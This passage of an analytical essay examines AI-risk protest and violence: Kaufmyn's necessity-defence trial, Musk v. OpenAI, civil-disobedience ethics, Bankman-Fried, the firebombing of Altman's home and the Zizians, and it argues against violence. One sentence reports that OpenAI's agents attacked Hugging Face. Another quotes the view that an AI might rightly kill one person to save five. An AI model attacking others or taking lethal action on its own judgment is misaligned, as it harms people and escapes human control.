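Hardly anyone doubts that Kaufmyn is sincere. She faced up to a year in jail and had already served short terms for protesting about nuclear weapons and foreign wars. But under the jury instruction, jurors must decide whether she believed that blocking the door was *necessary* to prevent the harm, and believing that AI is dangerous is not enough. Reichstadter told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world", though someone can think attention is useful without thinking they had to break the law to get it.

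The same gap weakens her claim that her belief was reasonable. Russell's testimony helped show that informed people fear advanced AI. So did Altman's remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us", which Gazetteer SF says Kaufmyn gave as one of her reasons. A juror could have accepted this and still thought no reasonable person would believe the chain was necessary.

The jury also had to decide what a reasonable person would have believed in February 2025, when she acted. The verdict came weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and she went to jail a month after the attack. She has said she is beginning to feel vindicated by the growing alarm. The attack may be evidence that the danger is real, but it doesn't change what was reasonable to believe when she acted.

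Kaufmyn had a stronger case that the blockade created no greater danger than the one she feared. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety for a cause. A chained door can trap people in a fire, but OpenAI's offices were closed and the police cut the chain. Kaufmyn also hadn't helped to cause the emergency, if there was one. An engineer who sabotaged a dangerous model he had helped to build would find that harder to prove.

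Kaufmyn could therefore be right about AI, and have excellent evidence, and still have no defence. The defence requires an emergency and no legal alternative, and both depend on her situation, however sincere she is.

### Climate protesters and their juries

Climate activists have tried the same defence for years, with experts to support them. In September 2014, five protesters known as the Delta 5 blocked an oil train in Washington state. At their trial in January 2016, Judge Anthony Howard let their experts testify about climate change and the dangers of oil trains. Their supporters thought no American court had heard such a defence for climate disobedience before (The Stranger, 2016). Howard then told the jurors they could not consider the defence. They convicted the five of trespassing but acquitted them of obstructing the train.

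Five years later, Washington's Supreme Court was more generous to George Taylor, a pastor who had also blocked trains. It ruled that he could argue necessity, because a legal alternative has to be effective and he had evidence that his earlier lawful efforts had failed. Under that reasoning, Kaufmyn might at least have been able to argue that protesting on the pavement was not an effective alternative.

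In 2007 six Greenpeace activists in England tried to shut down the Kingsnorth coal power station and painted the prime minister's first name on its chimney. The climate scientist James Hansen testified for them, as Russell later did for Kaufmyn, and in 2008 the jury acquitted them of causing about £30,000 of damage. They relied on a different defence, which covers people who damage property to protect other property. It requires an honest belief that the other property needs immediate protection, but the belief doesn't have to be reasonable. Kaufmyn faced a stricter test. Hansen could also describe damage that climate change was already causing, while Russell had to persuade jurors about systems nobody had built.

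Relaxing California's rules on the necessity defence, as people who sympathise with Kaufmyn may want, would also help protesters with other causes. Some opponents of abortion believe that it kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and they can be as sincere as Kaufmyn. In 1991 a California court refused the defence to someone who had committed crimes while demonstrating outside an abortion clinic, because abortion was a protected right. Building advanced AI is not a constitutional right of that kind, but it is lawful, and judges are reluctant to let juries overrule lawmakers case by case.

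Courts do accept the defence in smaller, more immediate cases. In 1998 the Court of Appeal held that a homeless man who broke a local ban by sleeping in a park was entitled to have a jury consider the defence. He had evidence that going without sleep would harm him and that he had nowhere else to go that night.

### Being wrong about the law

The ruling against Hsiung also helps sincere protesters in one way. Some crimes require a particular intention, and the judges held that an honest mistake about the law can show that the defendant didn't have it. A law professor and a former prosecutor had written opinions saying that Hsiung could lawfully enter the farms. They were wrong about necessity, but the court held that the jury should have heard that he believed them. It therefore overturned two of his three convictions, including one for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business.

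Kaufmyn's jury convicted her of the same offence. An honest belief in Reichstadter's "right of necessity" might have helped her against that charge, but she would have needed evidence that she believed she was acting lawfully. Kirchner had announced through a bullhorn that the blockade was an "act of civil disobedience", which usually means breaking the law on purpose.

The argument has other limits. The court upheld Hsiung's conviction for refusing to leave, because that crime doesn't require the same kind of intention. Simpson warns in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that an opinion from a lawyer who supports the cause may undermine a claim of good faith. The ruling may not last, since Roemer (2026) reports in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* that both the state's attorney general and animal rights advocates want California's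 Supreme Court to settle the question of necessity.

### Extinction at the Musk trial

Russell also testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where the danger of AI mattered much less. Musk claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped found. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk wanted OpenAI's for-profit structure ended and $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust. Russell was his only expert witness on AI.

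In a motion, OpenAI's lawyers called Russell a "prominent AI doomer". "Doomer" is a mostly pejorative word for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely or worth great effort to prevent. The insult was strange coming from OpenAI, since Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which warned of the risk of extinction from AI. The lawyers could fairly have questioned Russell's estimates or his relevance to the case, but calling him a doomer addressed neither issue.

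On 30 April 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Russell took the stand four days later and, according to ABC News, told the court that whichever company developed AGI first would have "a very big advantage". SecurityWeek notes that the dangers of AI still came up at the trial despite the judge's earlier warning to the lawyers.

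Limiting Russell's testimony was sensible, whatever one thinks of his fears. The jurors had to decide what Altman and Brockman had promised and whether they had kept their word, and neither question depended on whether their work was dangerous. Hearing about human extinction might have made the jurors angrier without helping them answer either one. Even with that topic excluded, eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) concluded that his evidence did not reach the central legal question. At Kaufmyn's trial, by contrast, the danger of AI was an essential part of her defence.

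On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman verdict* (2026) explains that the finding defeated his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and that his claim against Microsoft for assisting the breach failed with them. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

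The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because the jurors could find that Musk had waited too long to sue without clearing anyone of wrongdoing. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told The American Lawyer (2026) that the argument about lateness "largely overlapped" with the company's defence on the merits, but she has an interest in making the victory look broader.

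### Accepting the punishment

A protester without a legal excuse may still have a moral one. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy. Those who take part accept the legal consequences, which shows other citizens that they are sincere and still respect the legal system as a whole. They can admit guilt and maintain that they were right to act, so they don't need the necessity defence.

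Kaufmyn's protest fits most of this description. She acted openly, hurt nobody and told reporters before the trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences". Much of her aim was to get people to hear evidence about AI, and a trespass trial would have had little room for it without a necessity defence. This helps explain why she pleaded not guilty, although asking the jury to spare her the consequences may seem inconsistent with being willing to accept them.

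Whether the protest was justified is harder to say. Rawls thought civil disobedience should normally be a last resort, after sincere appeals to the majority have failed. He also wanted to reserve it for clear injustices, such as denying a minority the vote, because protesters are appealing to a sense of justice that the majority already shares. Most people who disagree with Kaufmyn disagree about the facts, and they can't use their sense of justice to work out whether AI will escape human control.

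She has a better argument if she says the injustice is the lack of consent. On the steps of City Hall before the trial, Krueger said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could agree that a company has no right to impose it on people who never accepted it. People who think the risk is close to zero will still reject this argument.

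Krueger has also said that Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks broke the segregation rules she was protesting, whereas Kaufmyn doesn't object to trespass laws. Rawls didn't think this difference mattered much. He pointed out that if a government passed an unjust law on treason, nobody would expect protesters to commit treason. Similarly, Kaufmyn couldn't disobey OpenAI's decision to train a new model, so if she was going to break a law in protest, it had to be some other law.

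The judges who ruled against the missile protesters in 1985 acknowledged that history may justify people whom the courts convict, but wrote that those who defy the law "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions" and hope that historians will be kind. Kaufmyn has borne those consequences, but if she is right about extinction and nobody prevents it, no historians will be left to judge her.

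## Would a risk of extinction justify fraud or violence?

Kaufmyn, who believed AI could soon kill everyone, sat in front of a chained door and hurt nobody. Most people would break far more serious laws than trespass to save eight billion lives, and critics ask why those who share her belief don't.

### The charge

The donor in the earlier example could pay for a research post that saved 400 lives in expectation. If she thought that killing one person would lower the risk of extinction as much as funding the post, then by the same calculation she should kill that person. The case for fraud would be even stronger, since a fraud need not kill anyone and the money could pay for many research posts. Critics conclude that a believer who condemns such acts is either inconsistent, because she drops her own reasoning when she dislikes the answer, or insincere, because she doesn't really think everyone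 may die.

Believers who reject consequentialism still face an argument for violence. Most people think a bystander may use force against someone who is about to commit murder. If AI companies have "put a gun to all of our heads", as Krueger said, the same principle seems to permit force against them.

The weaker part of the argument is the accusation that people who fear extinction from AI but don't turn to violence must be insincere. Many people believe abortion kills children or factory farms torture billions of animals. Hardly any of them turn to violence, yet few observers conclude that the rest are lying. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz complains that critics treat anyone who calls violence ineffective as if they would support it if it worked. He says violence "would be immoral even if it were effective", and that people stress its ineffectiveness because nearly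 everyone already agrees it is wrong.

The accusation of inconsistency succeeds against naive consequentialism, the practice of breaking ordinary moral rules whenever one expects a better result, without allowing for error, bias or loss of trust. The best-known person accused of living by it is Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### Bankman-Fried's bets

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, with a caveat about whether the new worlds were really separate, and would keep playing double or nothing. Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to something enormously valuable.

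Each bet multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After ten bets, the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times what he started with. But he has money left only if he wins all ten, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The average rises only because about one player in 840 finishes with 1,024 times his stake.

Under a standard formula called the Kelly criterion, a gambler who wants his money to grow over many such bets would risk only 2% of it each time. Bankman-Fried had argued publicly in 2020 for betting more than the Kelly amount. He planned to give his money away, and he thought a second billion could do nearly as much good as the first, even though it would add little to a rich man's own happiness. That argument is fair for a small donor among thousands, but it fails if the donor is so large that his causes would collapse if he lost his money, or if he is betting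 other people's money.

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, was secretly letting his trading firm, Alameda Research, use its customers' deposits. When customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted him a year later of seven charges of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

By then he had become one of the largest donors to effective altruism. His Future Fund, which counted AI among its main concerns, said it had committed about $160 million by September 2022. FTX and Alameda also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned, charities lost grants they had been counting on, and lawyers for the bankrupt company tried to recover money already paid to some charities.

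Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, gave the best evidence that Bankman-Fried's philosophy mattered. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian, thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit that view, and said he would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world if the other outcome made the world more than twice as good. She was hoping for a shorter sentence, but her account of the coin toss closely matches what he had told Cowen.

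There are also reasons to doubt the connection. Bankman-Fried denied that he had meant to defraud anyone. When Kelsey Piper asked him after the collapse whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front, he said a lot of it was, though he later said he had been misunderstood. Many financiers have taken their customers' money without a philosophical reason for doing so. Ellison's evidence suggests that his views made it easier for him to ignore rules, but it doesn't show that he stole to prevent an AI catastrophe. In public he spoke at least as much about pandemics as about AI.

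Effective altruists had also warned against this kind of reasoning. William MacAskill, the philosopher who first encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give away, argued against violating rights for the greater good in *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse. In September 2022 Karnofsky wrote that trying to maximise any one thing is dangerous, and that effective altruism was safe only because most of its members were moderate in practice. But a movement that praises people for following arguments to their conclusions can't rely on all of them to be moderate.

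FTX's customers were luckier than its charities. Cryptocurrency prices recovered, and the bankruptcy team sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, so most customers were due to get back more than their accounts had been worth in dollars on the day FTX failed. The judge compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who gambles with his loot in Las Vegas and wins, and refused to count the expected repayments in his favour.

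### Would violence work?

Believers most often answer the charge by saying that violence would fail and discredit them. There is a good argument for this in the case of AI, because frightening or killing an executive would leave his company's models, computers and staff in place, and rival companies would carry on. An attack would also give laboratories a reason to become more secretive and governments a reason to treat peaceful critics as a threat.

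Evidence from other movements also mostly suggests that violence makes a campaign less likely to succeed. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

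But a movement can gain from extremists it rejects, whom sociologists call a radical flank. In two online experiments in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had 2,772 people read about animal rights or climate groups. People supported a moderate group more if another group in the same movement used tactics such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, makes a similar point about AI in Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, saying the movement is gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticise its radical fringe.

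These experiments measured what people thought shortly after reading a description, so they can't show how the public or Congress would respond to a murder. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied real non-violent campaigns and found that an armed group fighting for the same goal had no consistent effect on success and tended to reduce participation. The moderates in the experiments also benefited only by contrast, and they would lose that advantage if they defended the violence.

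Violence is therefore unlikely to help the cause, but nobody can promise that it will always fail. That matters because in the believer's calculation the victim's life hardly counts against 400 others. If she relies on consequences alone, her objection to murder depends on a forecast about public opinion, and she would have to change her mind if the forecast changed. Critics are right to find that disturbing, so she needs a reason that doesn't depend on consequences alone.

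### People who feel sure

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why a consequentialist should distrust her own forecast. He argues that humans run on "corrupted hardware" because evolution favoured people who sincerely believed they should seize power for the good of the tribe and then used it for themselves. If someone concludes that she should break the rules for everyone's benefit, that is evidence that her reasoning has gone wrong. A firm rule against doing so will therefore have better consequences than judging each case separately.

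Yudkowsky says an AI without these biases might be right to kill one person to save five. He refuses to say the same of himself, because a human can't know that there is no other way to save the five.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading a feeling of certainty can be. Suppose that 100 out of a million plans for violence would prevent a catastrophe, and that people judge any plan correctly 99% of the time. They would approve 99 of the good plans, but also about 9,999 of the bad ones. Someone who felt sure about her plan would therefore have about a 1% chance of being right.

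A consequentialist could reply that a 1% chance of saving everyone is still worth a great deal. That would be true if the other 99% of plans did nothing, but they might make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by ending cooperation between laboratories and their critics. If a good plan eliminated a 5% risk of extinction, the bad plans would cancel the whole expected gain by raising the risk by only about 0.05 percentage points on average.

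Yudkowsky's argument fits Bankman-Fried well, since breaking the rules made him rich and powerful. It fits less well with an attacker who expects to spend his life in prison, though the idea of being the hero who saved humanity may still tempt him. It also applies to some lawful acts, such as running a frontier laboratory because one has decided that the world will be safer if one does.

### Rights and promises

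Many people would say that these calculations are irrelevant, because Altman has a right not to be killed and FTX had promised its customers that their deposits belonged to them. Customers can't rely on such a promise if the company can break it whenever it finds a better use for the money.

Robert Nozick gives the classic account of such limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treats rights as constraints on what anyone may do, rather than as goods to be added up. A person may not commit one murder even to prevent two others. On this view, it is consistent to believe that extinction is the worst thing that could happen and still refuse to kill to prevent it.

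Hardly anyone would refuse to tell a single lie if it would certainly save eight billion people. Nozick himself left open whether rights hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". Many philosophers think that rights can be overridden when the harm from respecting them is above some threshold, and critics can say that extinction must be above it.

But the threshold applies to what an act would achieve, and an act against a huge danger may achieve very little. Someone who kills to lower the risk from 5% to 4.999995% has almost certainly killed for nothing. Michael Walzer takes a similar position on war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argues that a country facing a "supreme emergency", such as Britain in 1940, may override the rights of innocent people, but only if the danger is both close and of the worst kind. He notes that people don't usually allow private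 individuals to do this even to save their own lives, and let them fight only their attackers.

That also answers the argument that violence would defend others. A man who drives too fast endangers everyone on the road, but pedestrians may not go to his house and shoot him. They may use force only if he is about to run someone down and force would stop him. An executive is one of thousands of people at a company that may one day build a dangerous machine, and is much more like the speeding driver at home than the driver about to run someone down.

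### Ten people with the same idea

Suppose ten people each consider an act that would do harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. If any of them can do it alone, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It can happen even if nobody in the group is especially reckless, because the person who most overestimates the act's benefits can go ahead without the others' agreement.

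One remedy is for each person to act only if most of the group agrees. The chance that at least six of the ten wrongly approve the act is about 1 in 7,000. The rule also rarely blocks an act that would help. If each person has a 90% chance of recognizing such an act, at least six will do so more than 99.8% of the time.

Both figures hold only if the ten people make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same forum and trust the same writers, one bad argument could persuade most of them, so they should also ask people outside the group. Violence clearly fails this test. Almost everyone who fears AI condemns violence, as do nearly all the politicians, scientists and voters whose help the believers want.

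The rule could also stop useful acts. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement when most of his colleagues signed, and Hinton spoke out about the dangers of AI when many researchers thought such fears foolish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg don't want people to follow the majority in everything. The case for following it is strongest when one person can impose a serious and irreversible harm on everyone else. Kokotajlo didn't need anyone else's approval because he mainly risked his own money.

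As a movement grows, it becomes more likely that at least one member will turn to violence. If 100,000 people fear extinction and each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding on violence, the chance that at least one of them will is about 63%. An attack can therefore be very weak evidence about the movement it came from.

### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. Guards said he had threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction".

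State prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, among other offences. AP's *Hombre acusado de attacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* reports that he pleaded not guilty in May and the state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges over the firebomb, with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years.

Moreno-Gama's lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of seeking favour with a billionaire. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that prosecutors would have treated an attack on any resident the same way (El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026)). In July Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could make him eligible for a programme offering treatment instead of prosecution,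 though the defence wasn't asking for this yet. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

If prosecutors are right about the document, fear of AI shaped his choice of target. Whether it also caused the violence is less clear. His parents said he had only recently developed mental health problems and had never harmed anyone. The FBI called the attack planned, but people can plan during psychosis, and their delusions may draw on whatever already frightens them. Jessica Taylor described something similar in her own breakdown, which led to no violence.

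Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a gunshot near the house. Some early reports called it a second attack on Altman, but OpenAI's spokesperson said it was unrelated and that nothing suggested anyone had targeted his home.

Violence over AI isn't always about the risk of extinction either. Three days before the firebombing, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note that read "no data centers".

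### Kirchner and the Zizians

Sam Kirchner, who helped found Stop AI, frightened his friends. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. Both wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow. Stop AI expelled Kirchner in November 2025 after he allegedly punched another of its leaders. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer* reports that he told a friend it was too late for non-violence. He then disappeared.

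Members of Stop AI warned the police and OpenAI that the company's staff might be in danger, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and in July 2026 his whereabouts were still unknown. A remark made in anger is not a crime, and he may never have intended to hurt anyone. His friends were still right to give the warning, because after what he had said they could not rule out an attack.

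People often cite the Zizians as proof that fear of AI leads to killing. Outsiders named this small offshoot of the rationalist community after Ziz LaSota, but its members don't accept the name or agree that they have a leader. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths, including those of two of its own associates.

Curtis Lind, a California landlord who was suing some of the group's members for unpaid rent, said that several people stabbed him in November 2022. He shot two of them, and one died. Two others from the group are due to stand trial over that death in January 2027. Lind was killed in January 2025, before he could testify, and prosecutors have charged another associate of the group with his murder. The parents of Michelle Zajko, a member of the group, were shot dead in Pennsylvania at the end of 2022, and prosecutors charged her with their murder in June 2026.

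The other two people died in a shooting during a traffic stop in Vermont in January 2025. They were David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and an associate of the group who was travelling with Teresa Youngblut. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to killing Maland and could face the death penalty. A judge complained in September about how slowly the two sides were sharing evidence (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026). Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the stop. Agents said they were checking her companion's visa, but the lawyers say the agents already knew it was valid (NEPM, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026).

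Prosecutors haven't charged LaSota over any of the deaths. She is in custody on a federal gun charge that carries up to 15 years in prison, and she denies it, according to Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*. Fenton (2026) had reported, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*, that she would defend herself, and in November she won permission to do so.

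None of these people died because of their work on AI. The alleged motives involve rent, a witness and a family, and nobody has shown why the shooting in Vermont began. The group's members cared intensely about animals, had unusual theories about the two halves of the brain, and thought a moral person should never give in to a threat. LaSota once hoped to work on AI safety but came to see MIRI and CFAR as corrupt. The Zizians are better evidence of what can happen when an isolated group takes its reasoning to extremes than of how fear of extinction affects people.

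### When states use force

In March 2023, a week after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that it asked for too little. He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track the specialised chips used for this training. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of them, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that preventing such training was worth some risk of nuclear war.

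Andreessen wrote that year that believers were already calling for physical violence. Yudkowsky did propose that states threaten lethal force and, if necessary, use it. But supporting a law that someone will enforce is different from attacking people oneself. A woman can want the government to imprison tax evaders without thinking she has the right to imprison them herself.

A treaty backed by force has three advantages that private violence lacks. Everyone knows in advance what a treaty forbids, so a government can avoid attack by obeying. Altman could not have known what would satisfy the person who attacked his home. A treaty also requires many governments to agree, which protects against the unilateralist's curse, and it could cover every company at once.

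Still, a country that never signed the treaty hasn't consented to it, and an airstrike can fail in the same ways as other violence. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that the bombing pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined effort to build a bomb.

One can also weigh a strike's risk of nuclear war against its benefit. If a strike had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, it would kill 10 million people in expectation. To save as many lives, it would need to lower the risk of extinction by 0.125 percentage points. Yudkowsky can easily believe that it would, because he thinks extinction is nearly certain without a ban. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject the strike even if it removed the risk entirely. Governments with such different estimates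 would find it hard to agree on when to bomb, which is a good reason to settle disputes by inspection long before anyone considers a strike.

### Do speakers answer for their listeners?

After the attack on Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that putting such ideas into the world has consequences. Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", apparently referring to a critical article about him in The New Yorker. He also said fear of AI was justified, welcomed good-faith criticism, and asked everyone to tone down their language.

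Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly disagreed with Lehane. He thought that a few people might have encouraged the violence, but that it was wrong to lump all critics together as "doomers" and suggest they should keep quiet. After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe said they were fairer than he had first thought, because Lehane accepted that people had legitimate questions.

Lehane is right that words have consequences. If a warning reaches 100 million people and moves one in 50 million to violence, two people will turn violent. But the same would be true of a warning about a dangerous drug or an unsafe aircraft, and few people think experts should withhold those warnings. OpenAI can't consistently call talk of extinction irresponsible in itself, because Altman has signed a public statement about the risk of extinction.

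In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a newspaper should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a speaker could deserve punishment for saying the same thing to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. The speaker can see what his listeners are likely to do. By this standard, an essay that puts the risk of extinction at 10% is not incitement, but a post that calls a named executive a mass murderer comes much closer if it is written for people who are already discussing how to punish him.

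Mowshowitz asks others who share his fears to stop calling people murderers or evil, even if they think it accurate, and to stop saying that laboratories brought violence on themselves. They give up little by following this advice, because they can still say that a company is endangering everyone. That is a claim about the company's conduct that people can check, and it doesn't suggest that its staff deserve to be hurt. His own statement that all humans will probably die is far more frightening than most insults, but it doesn't single anyone out as a target.

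Groups also have some responsibility for the places where their supporters talk. Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's open chat server, none of them an explicit call for violence, according to Mowshowitz. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he was never a formal member. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Duffy reports that Moreno-Gama also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering a health insurance executive.

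We can't tell from these exchanges whether the groups' warnings influenced him or whether he sought the groups out because he was already afraid. The rule against violent talk was sensible, but it didn't help anyone judge whether the person asking was dangerous. Kirchner's friends knew him well enough to call the police. A moderator who sees one odd question from a stranger knows much less, and could reasonably ask what he meant before sending him away.
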